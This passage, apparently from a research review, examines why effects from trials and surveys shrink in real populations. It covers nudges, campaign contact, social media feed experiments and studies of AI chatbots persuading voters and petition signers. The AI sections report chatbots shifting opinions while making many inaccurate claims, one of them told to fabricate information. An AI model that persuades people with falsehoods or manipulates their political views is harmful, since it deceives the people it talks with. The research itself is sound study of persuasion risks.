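Even at a single utility, the people who receive a treatment first may differ from those who receive it later. Several utilities started with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save and learn from the report that they use more than their neighbors. In Allcott's data, a household whose use was 10 percentage points higher relative to its neighbors' saved an extra 0.27 percentage points. Homes with electric heating saved about 1 point more than others. As utilities added groups of customers, each new group saved on average 0.09 points less than the one before, though much of that decline disappears after controlling for the groups' electricity use.

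Starting with the most responsive people is sensible if a program can't reach everyone at once, but it is a mistake to apply their result to everyone else.

Allcott describes a more serious medical example. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Mortality was significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients there.

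### When the message arrives from a stranger

American students apply for government help with college costs through a form called the FAFSA, which many eligible students never complete. Earlier experiments, usually run with a school district, college or local charity, had found that texts and other reminders raised completion or enrollment at low cost. The median experiment involved 6,233 students. Bird and colleagues ran similar campaigns on more than 800,000 students, through a national college application portal and a state's portal.

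The researchers tested different wordings and delivery by text, email and post. They also offered personal advice to about 2,000 students. None of this had a detectable effect on financial aid or college enrollment overall. In the national trial, 82% of the control group enrolled in college, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than half a percentage point.

About 28% of the scheduled texts in the national trial never arrived, partly because of phone companies' spam filters. This lowered exposure, but if the missing texts were the whole problem, dividing the half-point ceiling by the 72% that arrived would raise it only to about 0.7 points. Half of the control students also received a basic text, which may have blurred the comparison. But in the state trial, the control group received no texts, more than 40% of treated students replied to theirs, and the campaign still had no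 effect on financial aid.

Bird and colleagues offer other explanations but cannot tell from their data which are right. A national portal has a weaker relationship with students than a local organization does. Its messages were more generic, so students may have guessed that everyone was getting them. Students may also have known more about the form than earlier cohorts did, so a reminder would have helped fewer of them.

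Other evidence suggests that the effect of a nudge may depend on who sends it. *The effect of nudges on federal student aid take-up*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that studies social programs, contrasts two text campaigns. In Texas, messages from high-school counselors raised the number of applications, although the gain shrank over the following months. In a campaign covering 70,000 students in fifteen states, similar messages from a representative of the College Board, a national testing organization, had no effect. The two studies involved different students, so the contrast does not prove that the sender made the difference.

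In the national trial, only 11.6% of the students offered personal advice ever answered a text. The group offered advice was too small to rule out a gain of 2 to 3 points, about what similar local programs achieve, so personal advice might still work at scale. But a national organization would need enough advisers to answer hundreds of thousands of students, and the program would no longer be cheap.

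### When people already receive other prompts

A nudge tested on people who have heard nothing may add little for people who have already had several reminders. Vaccination campaigns provide the best test of this. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* found that text reminders at a Los Angeles health system early in the vaccine rollout raised and sped up vaccination, especially when the wording made patients feel that a dose already belonged to them. A later study, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, gives the gain as 3.57 percentage points.

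It was unclear whether this would carry over to boosters, after patients had received many such messages. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (2024) reports three preregistered trials with 314,824 people, each using a different kind of prior evidence. One tested messages that had increased vaccination in earlier field experiments, another tested messages that had only raised people's stated intention to get vaccinated in an online study, and the third tested messages that scientists and laypeople had predicted would work.

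Reminders and the "ownership" wording, which had already worked in the field, raised booster uptake again. Messages chosen based on stated intentions or predictions, such as a suggestion to get the booster together with a flu shot or a correction of misconceptions, did not detectably increase uptake beyond a simple reminder. People's stated intentions were therefore a poor guide to which message to send.

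A larger trial in American pharmacies, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024), compared many approaches. Its text messages together produced an estimated 33,864 extra COVID-19 boosters and 10,756 extra flu shots. Offering people a free ride to the pharmacy added no measurable benefit, although experts and laypeople had forecast that it would. A standard reminder, which described the vaccine as recommended and waiting for the patient, achieved about 80% of the gain from the best message, and newer behavioral insights accounted for the rest.

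A pharmacy that sends no reminders can expect the full benefit of the best text, while one that already sends the standard reminder would gain only about a fifth as much by switching, even though both could accurately cite the same trial.

The government trials show less sign of saturation. The average effect was 1.34 percentage points when the control group already received some communication in the trial and 1.42 percentage points when it received none. But these averages come from different nudges on different subjects, not from a randomized comparison of people who have and have not heard the message before.

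### Which tested nudges governments keep

A nudge that works in a trial has no impact on a population if nobody uses it afterward. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. The cities later used the tested nudge in 27% of cases.

Adoption should have been easy in these cities. City staff had helped design the messages, lawyers and other officials had already given their input, and the cities had volunteered to work with the unit. The record is similar elsewhere. Linos cites a study of 41 trials funded by the US Agency for International Development, in which fewer than a third of the innovations reached wide use.

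The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and colleagues report that cities adopted 25% of nudges with a negative estimated effect, 25% of those with a positive but non-significant one, and 30% of those with a significant positive one. In the published figures, adoption rose from 17% for the third of nudges with the lowest effects to 38% for the third with the highest, but this difference could be due to chance. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cynically concludes from these numbers that running trials with a nudge unit is cool but putting the results into practice is not.

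DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the differences in adoption to inertia. If a city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial, it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). If the trial had introduced a new communication, it did so in 6 of 52 (12%). Cost does not seem to explain the gap, which was almost the same for electronic messages that cost next to nothing to send. Differences between cities do not seem to explain it either, since it persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. An existing letter goes out every year and only needs its text replaced, while a new one goes out again only if someone decides to send it. Cities whose original contact had left adopted 17% of nudges, compared with 33% where that person still worked there.

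Evidence did influence which version of a nudge cities adopted. In trials that tested several versions, cities that adopted one chose the most effective in five cases out of six. Agencies can therefore, in principle, improve on the average effect by keeping only their best message, but this applies only to the minority of trials that led to any change.

Estimates of population impact should therefore account for adoption separately. The nudges in these city trials raised the target behavior by 1.9 pp on average, or 19,000 people per million if every city used them. With 27% adoption, and assuming that adopted nudges work about as well as the rest, the expected gain is about 5,000 people per million. The average published effect would have implied 87,000.

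## Why does persuasion shrink outside survey experiments?

By the 1950s, laboratory experiments regularly showed that a single talk or film could change many people's attitudes, while surveys of real audiences found that campaigns and mass media changed very few. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, the psychologist Carl Hovland (1959) argued that these results did not conflict, because the two methods examined different situations.

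The main difference between the experiments and the surveys was who heard the message. Experimenters have a captive audience, which includes people who disagree with the message. At home, people mostly choose messages they already agree with, so their opinions can't change much. Experimenters also tended to pick subjects on which a single message could shift opinion, while the surveys covered voting and other matters people felt strongly about. Experimenters usually measured attitudes soon after the message, while survey researchers measured them much later. The source and setting mattered too, since a message heard in a classroom may carry the teacher's authority, and people at home can discuss it with friends who bring them back to their original view.

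The multiplication used to scale up an effect already includes factors for low exposure and fading. Self-selection and the choice of topic are harder to correct for because they change the size of the effect among people who are exposed.

### The same facts in a survey and in the news

*Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments with real events that carried the same information. In April 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, issued a warning about its finances. A few weeks earlier, two survey companies had shown randomly chosen participants a short passage with the facts the trustees were likely to announce, including the year the trust fund would run out. After the announcement, the companies surveyed people who had not seen the passage to find out what they had learned from the news. Barabas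 and Jerit repeated the comparison in 2008, when the government launched a new citizenship test.

The passages increased knowledge and changed opinions. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They did have effects among people who had probably seen the news coverage, but these were smaller than in the survey experiments and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

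The gap remained even when Barabas and Jerit looked only at people who had seen the news, which they had thought might eliminate it. Low exposure therefore can't be the whole explanation. This part of the evidence is weaker than the survey experiments because nobody randomly assigned people to follow the news. The researchers compared opinion change among likely and unlikely viewers, which removes only fixed differences between the groups.

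Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned half of 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a field experiment and half to a laboratory experiment. In the field experiment, half the households received a free Sunday subscription to the local newspaper, with a flyer saying they had won it in a drawing, and everyone later received a survey by mail. The researchers offered the other 6,000 voters $30 to come to a university campus, where a random half of those who came read four stories from the same newspapers on a screen. Both groups answered the same questions at about the same time.

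The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory than in the field, especially on opinion questions that participants could easily connect with the stories they had just read. Jerit and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Laboratory participants can hardly avoid the treatment, know that researchers are studying them, and answer within minutes. The gap narrowed when the delay between reading and answering was more similar in the two settings.

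Awareness of being studied is another factor beyond those on Hovland's list. People who have made an appointment and signed a consent form may read more carefully than usual or guess what the researchers hope to find. Households in the field could throw the paper away unread, and the researchers still included them in their averages. The larger laboratory effects therefore reflect both closer attention and guaranteed exposure to the message, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

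### Why rankings can agree when sizes differ

Laboratory results are still informative about effects in the field. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, searched about 80 papers and found 12 pairs of studies that tested closely matching treatments in both settings. The rank correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 1 means the treatments rank in the same order in both settings and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

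The comparison used ranks because many of the pairs measured outcomes on different scales. In one pair, the laboratory outcome was the number of computer mazes solved and the field outcome was children's speed in a footrace, and there is no accepted way to convert one into the other. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much effects shrink. Suppose three messages move opinion by 10, 6 and 3 points in a survey and by 2, 1.2 and 0.6 points in the field. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although every effect is only one fifth as large in the field. A campaign could use the survey to choose among the three messages, but a forecaster who used it to estimate how many people would change their minds would overestimate by a factor of five.

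The 0.73 correlation also depends on which comparisons researchers chose to make and publish. Coppock and Green illustrate this with eight invented pairs of laboratory and field experiments, whose effects have a correlation of only 0.14. If two pairs go unpublished, the correlation among the rest is 0.76. Most of the 12 real pairs concern money, effort or cooperation, and only two concern political messages. One of those two, the Tallahassee experiment, measured 17 outcomes. Coppock and Green counted only one to avoid giving the study too much weight, and counting all 17 lowers the correlation to 0.56. A later correction, *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)*, leaves the 0.73 unchanged but lowers a second estimate, which adjusts for chance error in the experiments, from 0.80 to 0.73.

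The psychologist Greg Mitchell made a larger comparison, covering 217 laboratory-field pairs from 82 meta-analyses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, he found close agreement overall but major differences between branches of psychology, with by far the closest agreement in workplace research. Agreement in ranking should therefore be checked for each subject. In the booster trials described in the previous section, messages that had raised people's stated intentions did no better than a plain reminder when researchers sent them to real patients.

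### What campaigns achieve with real voters

Election campaigns provide the largest body of field evidence on persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and ran nine more with a national canvassing organization. In these studies, real campaigns chose the voters and the messages.

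In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). For every million people contacted, the best estimate is 1,300 votes, and the top of the interval is 5,500.

Low exposure does not explain this result. In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassers gave either a political message or an unrelated one to people who had opened the door, so the comparison included only voters who had had a conversation. Combining these experiments with earlier studies of phone calls and doorstep visits gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Incompetence doesn't explain it either, since the same organization shifted support by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina. Rival campaigns did not cancel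 the effect by responding, because they did not know which voters were in the treatment group.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to party labels and the amount of information voters receive during a general election. By the final weeks, voters have already heard most of the arguments, and few have a reason to abandon their party. Results from other elections support this account. In ballot measures, where voters choose a policy without party labels beside the options, contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points. The average in party primaries was 4.5 points, though the confidence interval included zero.

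Some campaigns did persuade voters close to a general election, but under conditions that are hard to reproduce. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group first surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator often voted the other way. It then mailed the senator's record to those voters only, which changed their vote by about 4 points. A campaign could not do this for the whole electorate, because most voters don't answer surveys.

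Experiments on presidential advertising show that making sure people see a message does not always produce a large effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 34,000 people and 49 real advertisements. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, then answered questions. A campaign advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved the intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

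The effects also varied little between parties, between attack and promotional advertisements, and between contested and safe states. This weakens the common idea that a small average hides large effects on particular groups. Coppock and colleagues warn that if journals had printed only their statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and theorists might have invented explanations for the difference.

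In a field experiment on digital advertising, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) bought more than 1.1 million impressions and measured the actual vote in each precinct. They also found a small effect, estimated fairly precisely. So survey and field results are closer together for famous candidates than for Medicare's finances, mostly because the survey effects for those candidates were already small.

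Campaigns can do somewhat better than the average advertisement by testing several. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* covers an archive of 146 advertising experiments that 51 US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive includes every experiment, publication bias can't have inflated the results. The differences between advertisements were small but meaningful, and common theories of persuasion did little to predict which would work. A campaign that can afford to test many versions therefore has an advantage over one that has to guess.

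### How fast effects fade

Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which the same kind of contact had an effect months before an election. The table shows the approximate effects on support for the favored candidate, in percentage points. Only the first column of results is statistically significant.

| Type of contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured near election day | Contact near election day |
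|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits in a 2015 special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

The early effects had largely or entirely faded by election day, and the television effect disappeared within a week. Repeating the contact late in the campaign did not bring the early effects back. A survey experiment run in a quiet month and measured immediately resembles the first column, so it can mislead a forecaster about how long persuasion lasts and whether it would work at all in October.

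Effects on policy opinions sometimes last longer. In a study of newspaper opinion pieces that Baum and colleagues cite, about half the effect was gone after ten days, but the rest lasted up to a month. Their own experiments gave mixed results. A Fox News article against legalizing marijuana moved attitudes by 0.14 SD. The effect was about the same after one week and 0.22 SD after two. Participants chose their own article in the second week, so some of those articles may have reinforced the first one.

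Two further experiments dealt with breaking up large technology companies and had no second treatment. Participants who watched a clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, wanted to break up 0.49 more companies than those who watched a cooking clip, and 0.23 more a week later. A Fox News clip lowered the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, when the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect of a Fox News article on the same subject was close to zero after a week. Even for this one policy, the share of the effect that remained after a week ranged from nothing to about half, depending on the source and format, except that the estimate for an MSNBC article rose slightly.

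### Whether repeated exposure adds up

People who watch a partisan channel usually watch it often, so the effect of one clip could greatly understate the effect of regular viewing. Baum and colleagues tried to measure this by giving some participants partisan articles in two successive weeks. They found no reliable sign that two weeks of articles did more than one, but the estimates were extremely imprecise. The relevant part of the experiment split 1,194 people among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 in any one. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

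A precise answer would require a large sample. Baum and colleagues calculate that repeating their nine-group design for the Fox News treatment would take about 33,000 participants, even if the second article worked as well as the first. A three-group version would need about 11,000. If the second article had a weaker effect, as some earlier research suggests, both designs would need more participants.

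The total effect of repeated messages depends heavily on how fast each message's effect decays. Suppose a person receives one message a week, each message adds the same amount, and half of any effect disappears every week. The total after many weeks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds twice the effect of one message. If 90% survives each week, the limit is ten times the effect of one message. If half of each effect fades and the other half is permanent, the total keeps growing until repetition makes people stop listening. Experiments that follow people for only a week or two can't distinguish these patterns well.

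Coppock and colleagues found that one more presidential advertisement had similar effects on residents of contested states and on other Americans, though residents of contested states had already seen far more of this advertising. This is indirect evidence that advertisements do not quickly lose their force through repetition, so a long campaign might accomplish more than any single advertisement. The same might apply to the contacts that Kalla and Broockman studied, since they also measured the effect of one extra contact. Kalla and Broockman suggest that parties could measure a campaign's total effect directly by randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to districts.

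### Long conversations on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman cite a counterexample to their own findings, a kind of field persuasion that has had large, lasting effects. In an earlier experiment (Broockman and Kalla 2016), 56 canvassers in South Florida talked with voters for about ten minutes to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider the issue from that point of view. The conversations substantially reduced prejudice, and the effect was still present three months later. They also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, even after voters had heard arguments against it.

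The subject and the method probably made the difference, not the setting, because the campaign canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's election studies also talked to voters face to face on their doorsteps. Many voters had thought little about transgender rights and had no candidate's party label to guide their answers, and the canvassers who discussed the subject spent their time drawing out the voter's own experience. An election canvasser who recites a candidate's record offers information that the voter may have already heard and rejected.

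The trial involved 501 voters, about nine for each canvasser. Reaching a million voters at that rate would take more than 110,000 canvassers, and the conversations might get worse as organizers recruited less committed people. Chatbots interest persuasion researchers partly because they remove this limit on labor, but people still have to start the conversation and stay in it.

### Changing what people see for months

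Social media companies can change what people see every day, so experiments on their platforms come closer to testing accumulated exposure than any short clip does. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes.

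Allcott and colleagues (2024) went further and paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, in a study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The effects on polarization, turnout and views of the candidates were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not pass the preregistered test of significance. The users who left still had friends on the platforms, so the experiment can't show how politics would look if everybody left at once.

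Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found larger effects. During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Over ten days, this changed people's feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers targeted one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed on Facebook changed many things at once, some of which could have offset each other.

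In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on several issues, such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched the algorithm off did not move a comparable amount in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with.

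This asymmetry is one possible explanation for the null results from 2020. Most of the participants in the Meta experiments had used the platforms for years, so the experiments measured what happens when exposure changes or stops. If earlier exposure had already shaped their opinions and the accounts they followed, a few months with a different feed might not have undone those effects.

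## How persuasive is AI in experiments?

Campaign contact shortly before a general election changes almost no votes, and one presidential advertisement moved intended votes by less than a percentage point even in a survey. Researchers have reported shifts of around 10 points from a single chatbot conversation. The size of such a shift depends on the control group, which may have received no persuasive message, read a fixed text on the same subject, or faced a skilled human persuader. The shift is largest when the control group received no message, because texts and humans also persuade people.

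A forecast should compare the chatbot with whatever it would replace. If it replaces canvassers, the only relevant effect is how much more persuasive it is than they are.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK survey experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to move them toward an assigned position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points. As in the debater experiment, this is a change in the average rating, not the share of people who were persuaded.

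The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and the format:

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect before the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
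| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two releases of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. That difference produced a larger gain in persuasiveness than the 3.2 percentage points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

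Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which matched the earlier release of GPT-4o. An actor without access to the best commercial models could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot.

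The small gain from tailoring agrees with earlier work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals and generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found the same, and also found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. This second result conflicts with the gains of 2.9 and 3.6 pp from conversation. The later experiments that found those gains were much larger, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 pp.

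The versions that made more checkable factual claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra claim. Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, mostly by an AI system that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. For the later release of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions.

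With every method combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate. The researchers chose the best combination using one part of the data and measured its effect in another, so lucky results in the first part did not inflate the estimate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to be why the chatbot was persuasive, since one model the researchers told to fabricate information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

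### Against campaign advertisements

In *AI can change political opinions*, a news report on this study and one by Lin and colleagues, Petrova (2025) wrote that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. Neither study tested advertisements directly. Lin and colleagues compared their results with figures from older experiments, which had different participants and settings.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with an advocate's video in the same experiment. They tested seven models in two surveys with 19,145 people in total. In the first survey, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots or watched an unrelated video. Compared with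 the unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5 points.

The video therefore had two thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote about 600 words and the participant wrote 68. A campaign that gets limited attention from its audience might do better with the video, which viewers only have to watch.

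The second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker because the survey showed a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le substituted an estimate from their earlier study, where a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 pp. Reweighting that estimate to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9 pp, compared with 13.6 pp for the chatbots. About half of the chatbots' lead comes from the reweighting.

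Their second survey, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no human comparison, so the direct evidence that these chatbots outperform advertisements covers one issue, with opinions measured immediately afterward. Their earlier study, which used an older model, found no significant difference. Telling the models to use facts did not help overall this time, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

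### Against debaters and canvassers

Expert persuaders are a harder test for a chatbot than ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues) compared AI with 132 ordinary survey participants, 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. All of them tried to persuade people by text chat, and those people did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for cash prizes.

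The AI moved average agreement by 8.2 percentage points more than the ordinary participants did, 5.6 points more than the tournament winners, 4.6 more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

Speed and volume explain most of this lead. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers as campaign staff might. It shows that AI is more persuasive in typed conversation between strangers, but it did not test a canvasser on the doorstep or a friend the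 voter already trusts.

In another experiment, 18 canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The chatbot's lead in each type of comparison was:

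| Compared with | Chatbot's lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive message | 9.4 pp | Average agreement |
| A fixed message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 pp | Average agreement |
| An advocate's video on college tuition | 6.8 pp | Share of people in support |
| Professional canvassers, typing | 5.9 pp | Average agreement |
| Elite debaters, typing | 4.6 pp | Average agreement |

The table shows how much of a chatbot's total effect another persuader could have achieved. It can't be used to rank the human alternatives, because the rows come from different experiments and the video comparison uses a different outcome.

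### Chatbots for rival candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots before presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that brief chats moved people in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less. To measure the effect on intended votes, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot with people who had talked with the rival's:

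| Election | Chatbot argued for | Increase in intended votes for that candidate, compared with the rival's chatbot (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, the Harris chatbot raised intended votes for Harris by 2.1 pp, and the Trump chatbot raised intended votes for Trump by 1.4 pp. Using 3.1 pp as the gain from the Harris chatbot alone would overstate that gain by almost half. If both campaigns ran chatbots that reached the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

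The effects were smallest in the US presidential race, which fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that persuasion is hardest where party labels are strong and voters have already heard the arguments. They were still two to three times the 0.7 percentage points that Coppock and colleagues measured for presidential advertisements, although the studies were eight years apart and measured the change differently.

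The American chatbots also made supporters of the chatbot's candidate say they were more likely to vote. At least half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100%, and the effect came mostly from the others.

### How long the effects last

| Conversation | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing for a positive view of social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% |
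| GPT-4o on UK political issues | 1 month | Not comparable | Not comparable | 36–42% |
| AI on UK policies | Median 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Human persuaders on UK policies | Median 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

The first row comes from a test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment, and the second from the 707-issue study. The last two come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between humans and AI. Earlier follow-ups, including one of conversations about conspiracy theories, had stopped at two months.

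A forecaster can't extend the one-month figure by assuming a constant rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, and the effect of 12.9 percentage points (pp) would be undetectable. The effect measured at ten months was 1.9 pp, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. Most of the effect seems to fade in the first weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. This is tentative, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, and the researchers did not preregister the ten-month follow-up.

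The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points, so the choice between an AI and a skilled human would matter far less for an election ten months away than it does immediately after the conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers also did not find that people who had talked with the AI were more generous with a new £1 bonus than people in the control group.

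### When opinions and actions respond differently

Decay matters less for actions people have already taken, because a petition signature still counts after the signer's enthusiasm fades. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots asked participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

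Persuasive chatbots raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. They also increased support for the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero.

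This undermines forecasts that infer action from opinion. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts raised support for a petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for randomly generated instructions. The gains in signatures were similar, at about 12 and 13 pp, although a forecast based on opinions would have put the gain from the fact-based instructions almost three times higher. In the second experiment, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at gaining signatures. A campaign that wants people to act may therefore choose the wrong chatbot if it relies on research that ranks them by their effect on opinions.

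The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Participants' reports of what they learned are better evidence. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, but did not gain more signatures.

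One possible reason, from another analysis, is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Political scientists call changing opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilization. A survey that measured only opinions would miss much of the mobilization, because supporters' opinions hardly changed. A forecast of signatures should start from the number of people who already agree but haven't acted, while a forecast of changed minds should start from the number who are undecided or opposed.

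Forecasts of behavior based on opinion change can be too low or too high. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD. If half of the participants would have signed anyway, a change of that size in signing would be 7.5 pp, but signing actually rose by 19.7 pp. However, signing takes a minute and came right after the conversation, while voting usually comes days or weeks later and takes more effort. Even within these experiments, chatbots had less influence on a tedious task. When participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's organization, persuasion added 2.3 clicks on average, and one petition accounted for much of that gain.

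Lin and colleagues' study measured how people said they would vote, and stated intentions were a poor guide to what worked in the booster trials.

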